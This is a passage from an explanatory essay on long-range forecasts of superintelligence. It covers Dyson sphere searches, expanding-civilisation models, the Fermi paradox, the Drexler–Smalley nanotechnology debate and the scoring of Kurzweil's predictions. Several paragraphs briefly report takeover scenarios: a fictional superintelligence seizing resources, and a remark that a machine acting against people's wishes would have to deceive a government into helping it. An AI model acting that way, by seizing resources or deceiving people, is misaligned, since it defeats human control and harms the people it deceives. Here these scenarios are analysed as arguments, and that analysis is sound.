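All seven are red dwarfs, the smallest and coolest ordinary stars. In the best-fitting models, the structures covered between 3 and 16 percent of the star. Suazo and colleagues did not claim to have found Dyson spheres, and wrote that brightness measurements alone could not prove one exists. Their model is identical to one for a thin disc of warm dust. The search could also have missed real Dyson spheres, because the cut from 5,137 stars to 368 removed those with weak signals, not those with known natural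 explanations.

WISE's images at the two longest wavelengths are so blurred that a galaxy behind a star can merge with it. This had already eliminated 328 of the last 368 stars, and it soon cast doubt on the seven. Ren, Garrett and Siemion (2024), in *Background Contamination of the Project Hephaistos Dyson Spheres Candidates*, found radio sources close to candidates A, B and G. Red dwarfs rarely emit steady radio waves that strong, but galaxies with active black holes often do. The following year, sharper radio images in *High-resolution imaging of the radio source associated with Project Hephaistos* (2025) confirmed such a galaxy about five arcseconds from candidate G. (An arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree.)

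Ren, Garrett and colleagues (2026), in *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates*, then checked the other six candidates and three weaker ones by measuring whether the infrared light came from the star's exact position. They found significant contamination for B and C, suggestive evidence of it for A, and marginal evidence for E and F. Candidate D still appeared uncontaminated.

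The James Webb Space Telescope observed stars D and E in 2025, and *Project Hephaistos* (Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues, 2026) reports a background galaxy about one arcsecond from each. At a wavelength of 15 micrometres, star D supplies only about 2 percent of the combined light. A Dyson sphere of the kind the models described would lie within about one Earth–Sun distance of the star, too close for the telescope to separate the two.

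Astronomers have traced five of the seven candidates to background galaxies, and only A and F remain unsettled. Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, found nothing unusual about the seven stars themselves. Ren and colleagues cite an estimate that dusty galaxies are common enough for chance alignments to explain all seven candidates.

Even a confirmed Dyson sphere among these stars would not have been an example of Kurzweil's sixth epoch, because a civilisation that had saturated the Milky Way would have enclosed most of its stars, which has not happened. Hephaistos is better suited to finding civilisations that built around one star and did not spread to others.

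### What expanding civilisations would look like

In *On the visible size and geometry of aggressively expanding civilizations* (2015), the physicist S. Jay Olson calculated what an expansion between galaxies would look like from Earth. In the model, a few civilisations appear at random, spread in every direction at the same steady speed and visibly change each galaxy they reach. The rate at which they appear follows the number of Earth-like planets old enough to have produced intelligence.

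Nobody knows how many such civilisations there are, so Olson estimates how often they appear from our date of arrival. Expanding civilisations use up the places where young species like ours could evolve. The more of them there are, the earlier most young species must appear, and the later we have arrived by comparison. He tries a rate that makes our date average, one that makes it unusually late and one that makes it as likely as possible. The table gives the average share of the sky that the transformed regions would cover.

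| Expansion speed (share of light speed) | We arrived at the average time | Best-fitting rate | We arrived unusually late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 39% | 98% |
| 30% | 2.3% | 9.6% | 53% |
| 50% | 0.7% | 3.0% | 21% |
| 70% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 5.8% |
| 90% | 0.02% | 0.07% | 0.5% |

When any transformed region is visible, the nearest typically covers about 1 percent of the sky, give or take a factor of ten. It would probably be around a billion light-years away, farther than most of the galaxies in G-HAT, so that survey hardly tests the model. Olson suggests narrow but deep surveys scattered across the sky. If transformed regions cover 3 percent of the sky, about 100 randomly placed surveys would have a 95 percent chance of including one, but if they cover 0.07 percent, the same chance would require more than 4,000. Astronomers would also have to recognise a transformed galaxy.

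Fast expansion is hard to see because the probes arrive soon after the light from their civilisation. Suppose a civilisation starts expanding a billion light-years away, and ignore the expansion of space. Its light reaches us after a billion years. At half the speed of light, its probes arrive a billion years after that, but at 99 percent they arrive only about ten million years later. Kurzweil expects intelligence to spread at the highest speed physics allows, so an empty sky is weaker evidence against his claim than against claims of slower expansion.

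Robin Hanson, who proposed the growth modes described earlier, and three colleagues built a related model in "If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare" (2021). Their "grabby" civilisations expand, change the appearance of the space they occupy and prevent species like ours from arising there. The model is meant to explain why we exist so early. If evolution has to get through six very unlikely steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long has a million times the chance of producing intelligence. Small stars will keep burning for trillions of years, so most civilisations should appear long after ours. Hanson and his colleagues propose that grabby civilisations will have left no room for newcomers by then, so civilisations like ours have to appear early.

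Hanson and colleagues estimate that grabby civilisations already control 40 to 50 percent of the universe's volume, and that we could meet them in 200 million to two billion years. This is nearly the opposite of Kurzweil's conclusion, but both are consistent with the fact that we see no other civilisations. That fact doesn't count as a successful prediction of the model, because Hanson and colleagues used it to infer that the expansion must be fast. Their new prediction is that if expansion is slower and the changes are subtle, the borders of occupied regions should form large circular arcs across the sky. The argument that grabby civilisations set a deadline for others to appear would be weaker if planets around small stars turned out to be uninhabitable for most of the trillions of years those stars last.

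### An empty sky may be no surprise

Estimates of how often intelligence arises vary enormously. In *Constraints on the Lifespan of Intelligent Technological Civilizations in the Galaxy*, Rahvar and Rouhani (2026) assume in their optimistic case that every habitable Earth-like planet eventually produces a technological species. Tipler cites the biologist Francisco Ayala's estimate that the probability of intelligence evolving is less than 10^(−1,000,000), even on a planet that already has single-celled life.

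Most writers estimate the number of civilisations with the Drake equation, which multiplies factors such as the rate at which stars form, the share of planets that develop life and the lifetime of a civilisation. They usually use a single best guess for each factor. In "Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" (2018), Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord object that this hides the chance that several factors are very small at once.

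"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" gives a toy example in which nine factors are multiplied to get the chance that a star has a civilisation. Each factor is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 0.2. If every factor is set to its average of 0.1, one star in a billion has a civilisation, so a galaxy of 100 billion stars would have 100 on average and practically no chance of being empty. If the factors are instead drawn at random from their ranges, the galaxy is empty about 21 percent of the time. The average is still 100, because a few very crowded galaxies make up for the many sparse ones.

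"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" used ranges of input values meant to reflect current scientific knowledge. The widest by far was for the origin of life, whose plausible rates differ by many orders of magnitude. The paper put the chance that we are alone at between 53 and 99.6 percent for the galaxy, and between 39 and 85 percent for the observable universe. The estimates vary within these ranges depending on how strongly one counts the lack of detected civilisations as evidence.

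One objection is that life appeared soon after the young Earth cooled, which Rahvar and Rouhani take as a sign that it starts easily. This evidence is weaker than it looks because observers can only find themselves on a planet where life began, and perhaps only where it began early enough to leave time for intelligence. A better objection is that the result depends on how much weight Sandberg, Drexler and Ord give to extremely low rates. If chemists showed that life forms readily from ordinary ingredients, much of the paradox would return.

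If it is very uncertain how often life arises, our failure to detect other civilisations is only weak evidence against intelligence expanding through space, as in the last row of the Bayesian table. This removes an objection to Kurzweil's forecast but gives no reason to believe it. If there are no other civilisations, there are also no examples of intelligence transforming a galaxy.

### Other explanations of the silence

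Civilisations may die out before they spread. Rahvar and Rouhani start from about a million habitable planets in the galaxy, each able to support life for about five billion years. If every planet produces a technological species once, those species can last at most about 5,000 years on average. Otherwise, more than one would usually exist at a time. Rahvar and Rouhani stress that this is an upper bound, not a prediction. It is also very sensitive to the inputs, rising to five million years if only one planet in a thousand produces such a species.

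The Great Filter is Hanson's name for whatever makes it so unlikely that lifeless matter will become an expanding civilisation. Peacock (2018), in *Fermi and Lotka*, argues that the filter could be a long series of threats that few species survive, rather than a single disaster. He suggests that the number of survivors falls as a power of the number of threats, and borrows a formula from the statistics of scientific publishing, where the share of authors with *n* papers is about 0.6/*n*². By that formula, 60 species in every million would survive a hundred threats, whereas practically none would if each threat killed half of those remaining. Because a power law falls so slowly, Peacock's version makes the lack of evidence for other civilisations harder to explain than a constant risk from each threat would, unless the number of threats is enormous.

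Bostrom would regard the discovery that life had begun independently on Mars as bad news. It would make the early steps in life's development look easier, so the Great Filter would more probably lie ahead of us. Peacock would welcome signs of complex life elsewhere because they would suggest that life can survive many hazards. Bostrom's inference is stronger as long as we find no other civilisations, because the more confident we are that intelligence is common, the less confident we can be that it expands.

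Alternatively, civilisations may stay in their home systems. If they still use most of their star's light, the Milky Way should contain scattered Dyson spheres, which Hephaistos looks for. If they use little energy, waste-heat surveys will never find them, and this explanation leaves intact only the claim that intelligence is common. This explanation also requires every civilisation to make the same choice.

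Sandberg, Stuart Armstrong and Milan Ćirković proposed in 2017 that advanced civilisations might be lying dormant until the universe is colder, when erasing information will take less energy. They calculated that waiting until the far future could let a civilisation do up to 10^30 times as much computing. Charles Bennett, Hanson and Jess Riedel replied in 2019 that waiting brings no such advantage, because a civilisation can already dispose of its waste using the resources around it. Astronomers can check the proposal against the stars, since a civilisation saving energy for later would have good reason to stop stars from burning it. Stars are still shining in every galaxy we can see.

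Advanced civilisations might also be hard to detect. If their machinery is colder than assumed in G-HAT, it would give off heat at longer wavelengths, and astronomers could test this by searching at those wavelengths with other telescopes. No search could test the broader idea that civilisations hide using unknown technology, because it is consistent with every possible result.

Astronomers could refute Kurzweil's explanation that we are first by detecting a civilisation millions of years older than ours. If that civilisation had left its galaxy untouched, the discovery would also be direct evidence that intelligence can last that long without transforming its surroundings.

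## Design studies and magic-like capabilities

Arguments about the far future often bring in unknown technology by citing the British science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke, who held that any sufficiently advanced technology is indistinguishable from magic. Some writers conclude that a mind far more intelligent than ours would have magic-like capabilities, meaning capabilities so far beyond present technology that nobody today can say how they would work or what limits they would have. A few engineers have tried to be more specific by using known physics to calculate what machines that nobody can yet build could do.

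### Clarke's laws

The maxim about magic is the third of Clarke's three laws, and he published it in a letter to *Science* in 1968. His first, from 1962, is that a distinguished but elderly scientist is almost certainly right when calling something possible and very probably wrong when calling something impossible. The second is that people can find the limits of the possible only by going a little way past them.

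Clarke's first law is a claim about how often experts have been right, and people remember that record selectively. Experts who dismissed aircraft became famous for their mistake, but few people mention the Paris Academy of Sciences, which correctly stopped considering perpetual motion machines in 1775. Isaac Asimov added a corollary in 1977, which says that when the public fervently supports an idea that elderly scientists denounce, the scientists are probably right.

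Clarke's third law describes how a device looks to someone who doesn't understand it. Writers turn it into a prediction by comparing us with people in 1700, who could not have foreseen a smartphone. They argue that a superintelligence would be at least as far ahead of us as we are of those people, so it will do things that look like magic to us. The argument also depends on as much remaining for a superintelligence to discover as remained in 1700. That is doubtful for basic physics, because physicists now understand the laws that govern ordinary matter far better than anyone did then.

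The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky gave a more precise account of magic in "AGI Ruin" (2022). He argued that medieval craftsmen with full plans for an air conditioner might manage to build it and still not understand why the air came out cold, because the design uses facts about pressure and temperature that they had never heard of. A clever design that uses only familiar laws is less surprising, and it can't break the limits those laws impose, such as Lloyd's limits on computing. The stronger surprise, from a design that uses unfamiliar laws, is more likely where we know few of the rules, as with brains and living cells.

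Yudkowsky, the co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares, its president, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that if anyone builds a superhuman AI, people will by default lose control of it and die. Near the end of the book's fictional scenario, the AI boils the oceans for coolant and takes hydrogen from stars. In an online supplement, *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, they concede that these technologies are speculative. They think it is hard to predict which technologies a superintelligence would have, but easier to predict that they would run close to the limits of physics.

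### Newton and the iPhone

Rodney Brooks objects to this style of argument in the same MIT Technology Review article that describes his iPod forecast. He imagines bringing Isaac Newton to the chapel of Trinity College, Cambridge, and handing him an iPhone. The phone plays church music that Newton knows, shows him his own annotated copy of the *Principia* and does arithmetic very quickly. Newton understood optics and gravity but never separated chemistry from alchemy, and Brooks doubts that he could explain the device even roughly.

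Newton would also struggle to identify the phone's limits. He lived a century before Michael Faraday and knew nothing of charging a battery, so he might suppose that the phone works forever, as a prism does. Having seen it make light without fire, he might think it could also turn lead into gold. Brooks thinks we are in the same position with artificial general intelligence. Nobody knows its properties, so people can credit it with any power they like. He regards such arguments as faith because nothing could refute them.

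Newton could still have stated some limits correctly. His laws of motion apply to phones, so he would have known that a dropped phone would fall. He would have been wrong about electricity and chemistry, because he didn't know the relevant laws. Physics allows lead to be turned into gold. In 2025, physicists at CERN reported that near-collisions between lead nuclei in the Large Hadron Collider had produced about 29 trillionths of a gram of gold over several years. A phone can't do this, but Newton would have needed nuclear physics to explain why.

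Not knowing a device's limits also makes it harder to say that the device will be weak. In 2017, Brooks wrote that computers able to label a photo of people playing Frisbee had "no chance" of answering whether a person can eat a Frisbee. That was true of those systems, but AI models now answer such questions easily. This progress counts strongly against his judgement that AI research was mostly stuck on common sense.

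### Losing to a chess master

Defenders reply that we can be confident of an outcome without knowing how it will come about. In "Belief in Intelligence" (2008), Yudkowsky argued that believing Garry Kasparov is a brilliant chess player means expecting him to win, even if you can't predict his moves.

In chess, the Elo ratings make this confidence measurable. A player rated *D* points below the opponent has an expected score per game of

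1 / (1 + 10^(*D*/400)).

A novice rated 800 who plays a master rated 2,400 should therefore score about one point in 10,000 games. This prediction can be accurate without either player explaining the master's strategy.

The prediction works because the rules are fixed, both players have the same goal and start with equal forces, and thousands of players have been rated on one scale. No comparable rating exists for getting one's way in the world. The starting forces matter too. A grandmaster who starts with only a king cannot win, however badly the novice plays, because a lone king cannot give checkmate. Some games also leave little room for skill, such as noughts and crosses, where a perfect player can only draw against a careful child.

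A more basic difference is that the novice predicts only a loss, not that the master will play perfect chess. The analogy therefore gives some support to the claim that people would lose a conflict with a far more capable machine that had enough resources to fight, but almost none to the claim that the machine's technology would approach the limits of physics. Yudkowsky and Soares don't need the second claim for their main conclusion, and the takeover story in their book deliberately leaves out any general ability to build things atom by atom. According to a review in Lawfare, the book leaves three questions open, including whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

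### Whatever physics allows

Two philosophical arguments about vast capability refer to no particular machine. The physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, makes one of them in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), arguing that every physical transformation is either forbidden by the laws of nature or achievable with the right knowledge. He reasons that if a transformation stayed out of reach whatever anyone knew, that regularity would itself be a law of nature forbidding it.

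Deutsch's argument concerns what someone could do with the right knowledge, and it doesn't show that anyone could find that knowledge. Suppose a safe opens only for one string of 400 ones and zeros. Physics permits someone to open it, and the string would fit on a postcard. But if the lock gives no clues, the only way to find the string is to try combinations, and no civilisation could ever try them all, as with the 400-choice puzzle described earlier. Deutsch's conclusion is about what is possible, and he doesn't use it to forecast particular inventions. He thinks nobody can predict the future growth of knowledge. He also doubts that a superintelligence could understand anything that humans never could, since in his view humans need only enough time and memory.

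Nick Bostrom's technological completion conjecture, from "The Future of Humanity" (2009), is that people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological effort effectively ceases. On this view, people's choices affect when and in what order they obtain these capabilities, but not which ones they eventually have.

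Bostrom names two ways the conjecture could be false. Some possible technology might be so hard to develop that even endless effort would not produce it, as with the safe. Or people might do research forever without choosing to develop a particular technology, for example because of an effective worldwide ban. His argument also requires the effort to continue, which a catastrophe or a permanent loss of interest could prevent. The conjecture is most plausible for capabilities that are useful to many competing groups and that people can reach by several routes.

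### Exploratory engineering

K. Eric Drexler, an American engineer, developed a method he calls exploratory engineering for studying machines that nobody can yet build. The analyst chooses a task and designs a device for it using only well-tested physics. Where several designs would work, the analyst picks the easiest one to calculate, even if it performs poorly, and adds wide safety margins so that moderate errors won't change the conclusion. If the design still works on paper, physics permits a device at least that capable.

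The physicist Richard Feynman had reasoned in a similar way in a 1959 lecture, "There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom". He allowed 100 atoms for each bit of information and calculated that every book in the world would fit in a cube about an eighth of a millimetre wide. He knew the estimate was safe because DNA uses about 50 atoms per bit. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, another supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, compares this with a two-terabyte memory card. The card's storage element is 0.6 millimetres on each side and holds a fifty-seventh as much, so it is still about 6,000 times less dense than Feynman's cube. His claim that such density is possible has held up for more than sixty years, but his calculation did not indicate when engineers would reach it.

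Drexler's main study is *Nanosystems* (1992), a technical book on molecular manufacturing. He proposed machines that would perform mechanosynthesis, which means holding reactive molecules and pressing them together at chosen points. For the computers that would control these machines, he analysed sliding diamond rods instead of electronics because the rods' behaviour was easier to calculate. Four years later, he and the computer scientist Ralph Merkle analysed a more advanced design and found that it would give off 10,000 times less heat per operation, though they used less cautious assumptions.

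Robert Freitas, who studies medical uses of nanotechnology, applied the method to blood in 1998. He designed an artificial red blood cell one micrometre wide, essentially a pressure tank made of diamond or sapphire-like crystal. He conservatively calculated that the tank could withstand 100,000 atmospheres, so he set its operating pressure at 1,000. At that pressure, it would deliver 236 times as much oxygen as the same volume of natural red cells, enough for a person to hold their breath for about four hours.

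The hundredfold margin protects the design against errors in the strength of the tank, but not against clogged sensors or an immune attack on the cells, and it doesn't help anyone make the cells. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that this exact design might not work, but argue that an engineer needs only one working design. They also argue that natural blood is unlikely to be near the physical limit, because evolution can only build on small changes that are useful at every step.

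Cautious assumptions can also mislead when someone uses the result for a different purpose. Freitas later estimated how quickly tiny self-copying machines could consume the biosphere, and treated his figure as an upper bound. Yudkowsky and Soares say it was not an upper bound, because he had adopted a false assumption from *Nanosystems* about how much radiation shielding the machines would need. Assuming extra shielding is cautious when an engineer wants to show that a machine would work, but it can lead someone estimating how fast the machine could spread to underestimate its speed.

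### Drexler against Smalley

Drexler's first book, *Engines of Creation* (1986), had described molecular assemblers that could transform industry and medicine, but could also copy themselves out of control. Richard Smalley, a chemist who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, attacked the idea in *Scientific American* in 2001. He argued that an assembler would have to control every atom near a reaction at once, so it would need many fingers. Because the fingers would themselves be made of atoms, they would be too fat to fit in the space, and the atoms they handled would stick to them.

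That year, Drexler and several colleagues replied that many reactions involve only two partners, so a machine can fix one to a surface and hold the other with a single tool. They also argued that the problems can't be fundamental, because the ribosome, the molecular machine in every cell that joins amino acids into proteins, builds precise structures without suffering from either.

Drexler and Smalley then exchanged letters, which Baum (2003) published in *Chemical & Engineering News* under the title *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*. Drexler wrote that he had never proposed the fingers. He also quoted Smalley's own remark that scientists who call something impossible are probably wrong.

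Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme or ribosome could do precise chemistry, but he pointed out that these work in water and that living things have never made a silicon crystal or a piece of steel. He asked what other chemistry Drexler's factories would use. Drexler answered that they would contain no enzymes and no swarms of roaming robots. He said conveyors would carry molecules to positioning devices, and keeping the molecules apart until the right moment would prevent most unwanted reactions. Smalley replied that pushing molecules together usually produces the wrong reaction, and that he had seen no convincing argument that more than a very few reactions would work reliably.

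Drexler had the stronger argument about fingers, because the ribosome is an existing machine of the kind Smalley called impossible. It is a weaker answer to Smalley's later objection, since it works in water and makes only proteins. Smalley went too far when he treated Drexler's lack of a working strategy as a silent admission of defeat. But he asked a good question about the length of the list, which chemists could answer only by experiment.

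The US National Research Council reached a similar view in *A Matter of Size* (2006), its review of the federal nanotechnology programme. It concluded that researchers could calculate the theoretical performance of molecular manufacturing systems, but could not reliably predict which reactions, error rates and speeds the systems would achieve in practice. It did not find molecular manufacturing impossible, and it recommended funding experiments that could connect the calculations to physical systems.

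### Carbon atoms at 4 kelvin

Those experiments have begun to give results. In December 2025, Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues at CBN Nano Technologies, a Canadian company, introduced a suitable technique in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*. Their co-authors include Freitas and Merkle. An ordinary scanning tunnelling microscope moves a sharp tip over a surface and uses a small electric current to image the atoms. The team instead scattered tall molecules on the surface and used them to examine the end of a flat silicon chip and then alter it, first by removing hydrogen atoms.

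In May 2026, *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* reported adding carbon atoms to a silicon chip in pairs. Each tool molecule carried a pair attached to germanium. At 4 kelvin, close to absolute zero, the researchers switched off the voltage and brought the molecule and chip together repeatedly, slightly closer each time. The carbon pair bonded to the silicon and broke away from the germanium in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93 percent. The team repeated the process to make chains of four carbon atoms. A month later, *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* described adding carbon to bare silicon and removing single silicon atoms from it.

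These results contradict Smalley's view that such control requires a liquid, at least for these reactions. They don't show that many reactions can be controlled this way. A 93 percent success rate is also far too low for building a machine part. One of the gears that Drexler's followers have modelled contains about 3,500 atoms, so building it two atoms at a time would take about 1,750 steps. At this success rate, the chance of completing them all without an error is about one in 10^52. An even chance would require a failure rate of roughly one in 2,500 steps. The researchers can see when a step fails and might be able to repair it, which would allow a higher failure rate.

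Speed is a larger gap. The goals that Open Philanthropy quotes from *Nanosystems* include more than a million operations per second for each device. A kilogram of diamond contains 5 × 10^25 atoms, so even at a million atoms per second, a single device would need about 1.6 trillion years to build a kilogram. Drexler's plan to produce a kilogram in under three hours depends on about five million billion devices working together. Somebody would first have to make those devices, presumably with cruder ones, and no laboratory has demonstrated that step.

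### What thinking alone can buy

Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to close this gap quickly. Their best guess is that designing such machines is "mostly like a cognitive challenge" and would require a fairly short period of experiments and testing. Critics doubt that this period would be short, because they think some of the necessary information can come only from observing nature.

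In "That Alien Message" (2008), Yudkowsky wrote that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading theory. The apple falls about two centimetres in the fifteenth of a second that three frames cover. Newton's and Einstein's predictions for that fall differ by roughly a tenth of the width of an atom. A webcam can't detect so small a difference, so a superintelligence might think of relativity but couldn't learn from the video that it was true.

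Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, based his essay "Machines of Loving Grace" (2024) on the question of how much each increase in intelligence would contribute when something else limits progress. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, experiments take time, and some fields lack data. He noted that particle physicists already have plenty of theories and need results from accelerators to choose between them. Laws, habits and distrust slow the use of scientific discoveries, some systems are too complex to predict, and physics sets absolute limits. He expected intelligence to find ways around many of these obstacles over time, but not the limits set by physics.

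Amodei still predicted that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten, a tenfold speedup. If experiments and approvals take up 40 percent of a project's time, doing all the thinking instantly makes the project only 2.5 times as fast. A tenfold speedup requires everything except thinking to fit within a tenth of the project's current total time, so AI would have to shorten the experiments as well.

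Greater intelligence could sometimes speed up clinical trials. Amodei argues that trials are slow partly because many of the drugs barely work. Doubling a drug's effect cuts the number of patients needed to detect it to about a quarter, so choosing better drugs would make trials smaller and quicker. But a trial that measures survival after five years still takes five years, unless researchers find an earlier sign that predicts survival well enough for regulators to accept it.

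Gautam Mukunda, who teaches leadership at Yale, draws a wider lesson from the atomic bomb in a Bloomberg column republished by News India Times. Los Alamos gathered some of the century's best physicists in one place, like the "country of geniuses in a datacenter" that Amodei imagines. The historian Alex Wellerstein estimates that the laboratory accounted for about 4 percent of the Manhattan Project's cost of almost $2 billion. Plants in Tennessee and Washington that made uranium and plutonium accounted for 80 percent. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, told Congress in 1945 that scientists were essential to building the bomb but could not have built it alone.

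The 4 percent figure understates what intelligence contributed, because the plants depended on research in Chicago, New York and Berkeley. A share of spending also doesn't measure how much would have been achieved without it. Mukunda's stronger point is that the physicists could not have produced plutonium by thought alone. They had a government that could build factories for them, and a machine acting against people's wishes would need to find a substitute for that government or deceive one into helping.

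Mukunda also compares the Wright brothers with Samuel Langley, who had a far more powerful engine and $50,000 of government money but whose flying machine crashed into the Potomac in 1903. The Wrights tested as many as 200 wing shapes in a wind tunnel. He uses the story to argue that intelligence depends on fast feedback. The story also supports the opposing view, because the Wrights' best idea was to replace dangerous and expensive flights with cheap tests, and a superintelligence would presumably be good at inventing such tests.

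### Boats, chips and barnacles

George Hotz, who founded the driver-assistance company comma.ai, argues in *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence* (geohot, 2026) that the speed of human thought seldom holds up hardware work. He is responding to AI 2040, a scenario that includes a picture of a data centre in the ocean, and he asks whether its writers considered barnacles. His company makes hardware about as complex as a phone, and he describes suppliers sending the wrong part, a device failing after twenty minutes for no obvious reason, and a chip warping in the soldering oven. Cheap shipping from China takes three weeks by boat, and a chip takes three months to make with hardly any people involved.

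Better planning would shorten some of these delays, since a more careful buyer receives fewer wrong parts, but it would not shorten the three-month wait for a batch of chips. Yudkowsky and Soares expect superintelligences to think at least 10,000 times faster than people, and at that speed the wait would last 2,500 subjective years. Such an AI would have a strong reason to plan each batch well and to test thousands of designs in it. But it would still have to wait three months for the results, and some designs would depend on the previous batch's results.

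Defenders answer the objection about the cost of factories by pointing to self-copying machines. Yudkowsky and Soares note that algae already copy themselves in less than a day using sunlight. With enough light and nutrients, one gram that doubled every day would exceed a million tonnes after 40 days. If an AI could alter such cells or build tougher equivalents, the Manhattan Project's spending at Los Alamos would be a poor guide to what the AI could do. However, this answer requires a first working replicator, and Drexler came to regard free-roaming replicators as needlessly complicated and preferred desktop-sized factories.

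Hotz rejects the idea of a sudden takeover, but he writes that machines or some hybrid will probably succeed humanity in the long run. His disagreement with Yudkowsky and Soares is therefore partly about timing, which depends on how many rounds of testing must be done in sequence. At three months each, ten rounds would take two and a half years and a thousand would take 250 years. Nobody knows which number is closer to what a molecular factory would require, because existing molecular tools add or remove only an atom or two at a time.

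## Track records and expert judgement

When calculation does not give a date, people rely on the judgement of a famous forecaster or the average opinion of experts. They usually trust a forecaster because of past success, and several researchers have scored old long-range forecasts to check these records. Their results differ greatly, even for the same forecaster, so readers need to know the scoring rules to interpret a score.

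### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American research organisation, published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) asked eight experts to rate each forecast on a five-point scale from "Bingo", for a remarkable prediction that had come true, to "What?", short for "What were they thinking?". A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was at least "Okay", the second-best grade.

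About 45 percent of the forecasts passed. The judges gave their best ratings to forecasts of cheap worldwide communication, business computers, satellite broadcasts to homes and many uses of lasers, and their worst to forecasts of human hibernation, digging with nuclear explosives and cheap missile defence. They agreed most about plainly worded forecasts and least about vague ones, such as the forecast of new techniques for keeping fit.

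About 80 percent of the forecasts about computers and communication were correct, compared with fewer than about half in each of the other eight fields. Albright attributes the difference to computing and communication steadily becoming cheaper and more capable, a trend already visible in 1967. This supports Kurzweil's view that information technology is easier to forecast than other technology. However, some of the successful forecasts, such as widespread business use of computers, required little more than the continuation of an existing trend.

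It is harder to decide whether 45 percent is a good score. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, points out that nobody asked other experts in 1967 how likely the same innovations were, so there is no baseline. But the score can be compared with Kahn and Wiener's own confidence. They added a second list of 25 less likely innovations, which they called even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. That puts the chance of each between 17 and 83 percent, so they must have given each item on the main list a chance above 83 percent. They should have expected at least 83 successes, and they got about 45.

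### Five scores for one forecaster

Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) lists many predictions for 2009, 2019 and later years. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), he counted 147 predictions for 2009 and judged 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. He called a prediction "essentially correct" if he expected it to come true within a few years.

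Stuart Armstrong organised independent assessments of Ray Kurzweil's predictions for 2009, which he divided into 172 statements for *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013). According to *Assessing Kurzweil: the gory details*, nine volunteers rated the statements in random order on a scale from "true" to "false", with "cannot decide" in the middle. A second group of volunteers, recruited through the website Youtopia, rated the same statements more harshly.

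Armstrong repeated the exercise for 2019 with 105 statements and 34 volunteers. They used the same five-point scale, as described in *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports that 12 percent of the ratings were "true", 12 percent "weakly true" and 52 percent "false". The software engineer Dan Luu then graded a different set of Kurzweil's predictions, from a Wikipedia list that one of his business partners had cited as proof of Kurzweil's accuracy.

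| Scorer | Predictions | What counted as right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 147 for 2009 | Entirely or essentially correct | 86% |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 172 for 2009 | True or weakly true | 42% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 172 for 2009 | True or weakly true | 30% |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 105 for 2019 | True or weakly true | 24% |
| Luu | 59 for various years | True as written | 7% |

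### Why the scorers disagree

Vague wording accounts for part of the gap between Kurzweil's scoring of his predictions and his critics' scoring. He predicted that by 2009 personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry". One critic marked this false, but Kurzweil marks it true because people carry computers in shirt pockets, wear iPods as jewellery pins and have computers in their hearing aids. The critic's reading is more natural, since a phone in a pocket isn't embedded in the shirt. But Kurzweil can also point to health monitors woven into underwear, and it is unclear how many of those would make the practice common.

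Scorers also disagree about what counts as one prediction. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* reports that an earlier self-assessment covered 108 predictions from the same book. Kurzweil's later count was 147, and Armstrong's was 172. One passage predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel but that local roads would still be conventional. One volunteer marked the first half false and the second half true. Counted as two predictions, the passage scores 50 percent, even though its only bold claim failed.

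Evaluators can also disagree about a near miss because they differ on how well the product had to work. Kurzweil expected telephones that translate speech by 2009. He concedes that none were on sale that June but cites popular translation apps from the end of the year. Luu agrees that the product existed but marks the prediction false because translation was still close to useless in 2010.

The percentages from Armstrong's volunteers are shares of ratings, not of predictions. If ten people rate ten predictions and each prediction gets one "true" and nine "false", then ten percent of the ratings are "true" even though nine of the ten raters called each prediction false. When Luu averaged the 2019 ratings for each prediction, 3 of the 105 averages were closest to "true" and 32 were closest to "false".

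Luu's figure of 7 percent is at the strict end because he counts near misses as failures, and his sample includes only predictions that Wikipedia's editors had found interesting. Kurzweil's figure of 86 percent still looks untenable, because two separate groups using a lenient scale scored him below 50 percent on almost the same predictions.

A forecaster with a low score may still be useful if the predictions were bold. *Assessing Kurzweil* calls Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster with very poor self-assessment, arguing that even a 30 percent success rate is far better than chance for such specific claims. However, nobody has measured the success rate expected by chance, and Luu found that Kurzweil's correct predictions tended to be the safe ones, such as continued use of hearing implants and no economic collapse.

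### Late, or wrong?

Kurzweil's defenders often say he gets the direction right and the date slightly wrong. This is fair for some predictions. Live captions and useful machine translation arrived some years after he expected them, and in 1999 he predicted that neural networks would be widely used in 2019, which few others would have done.

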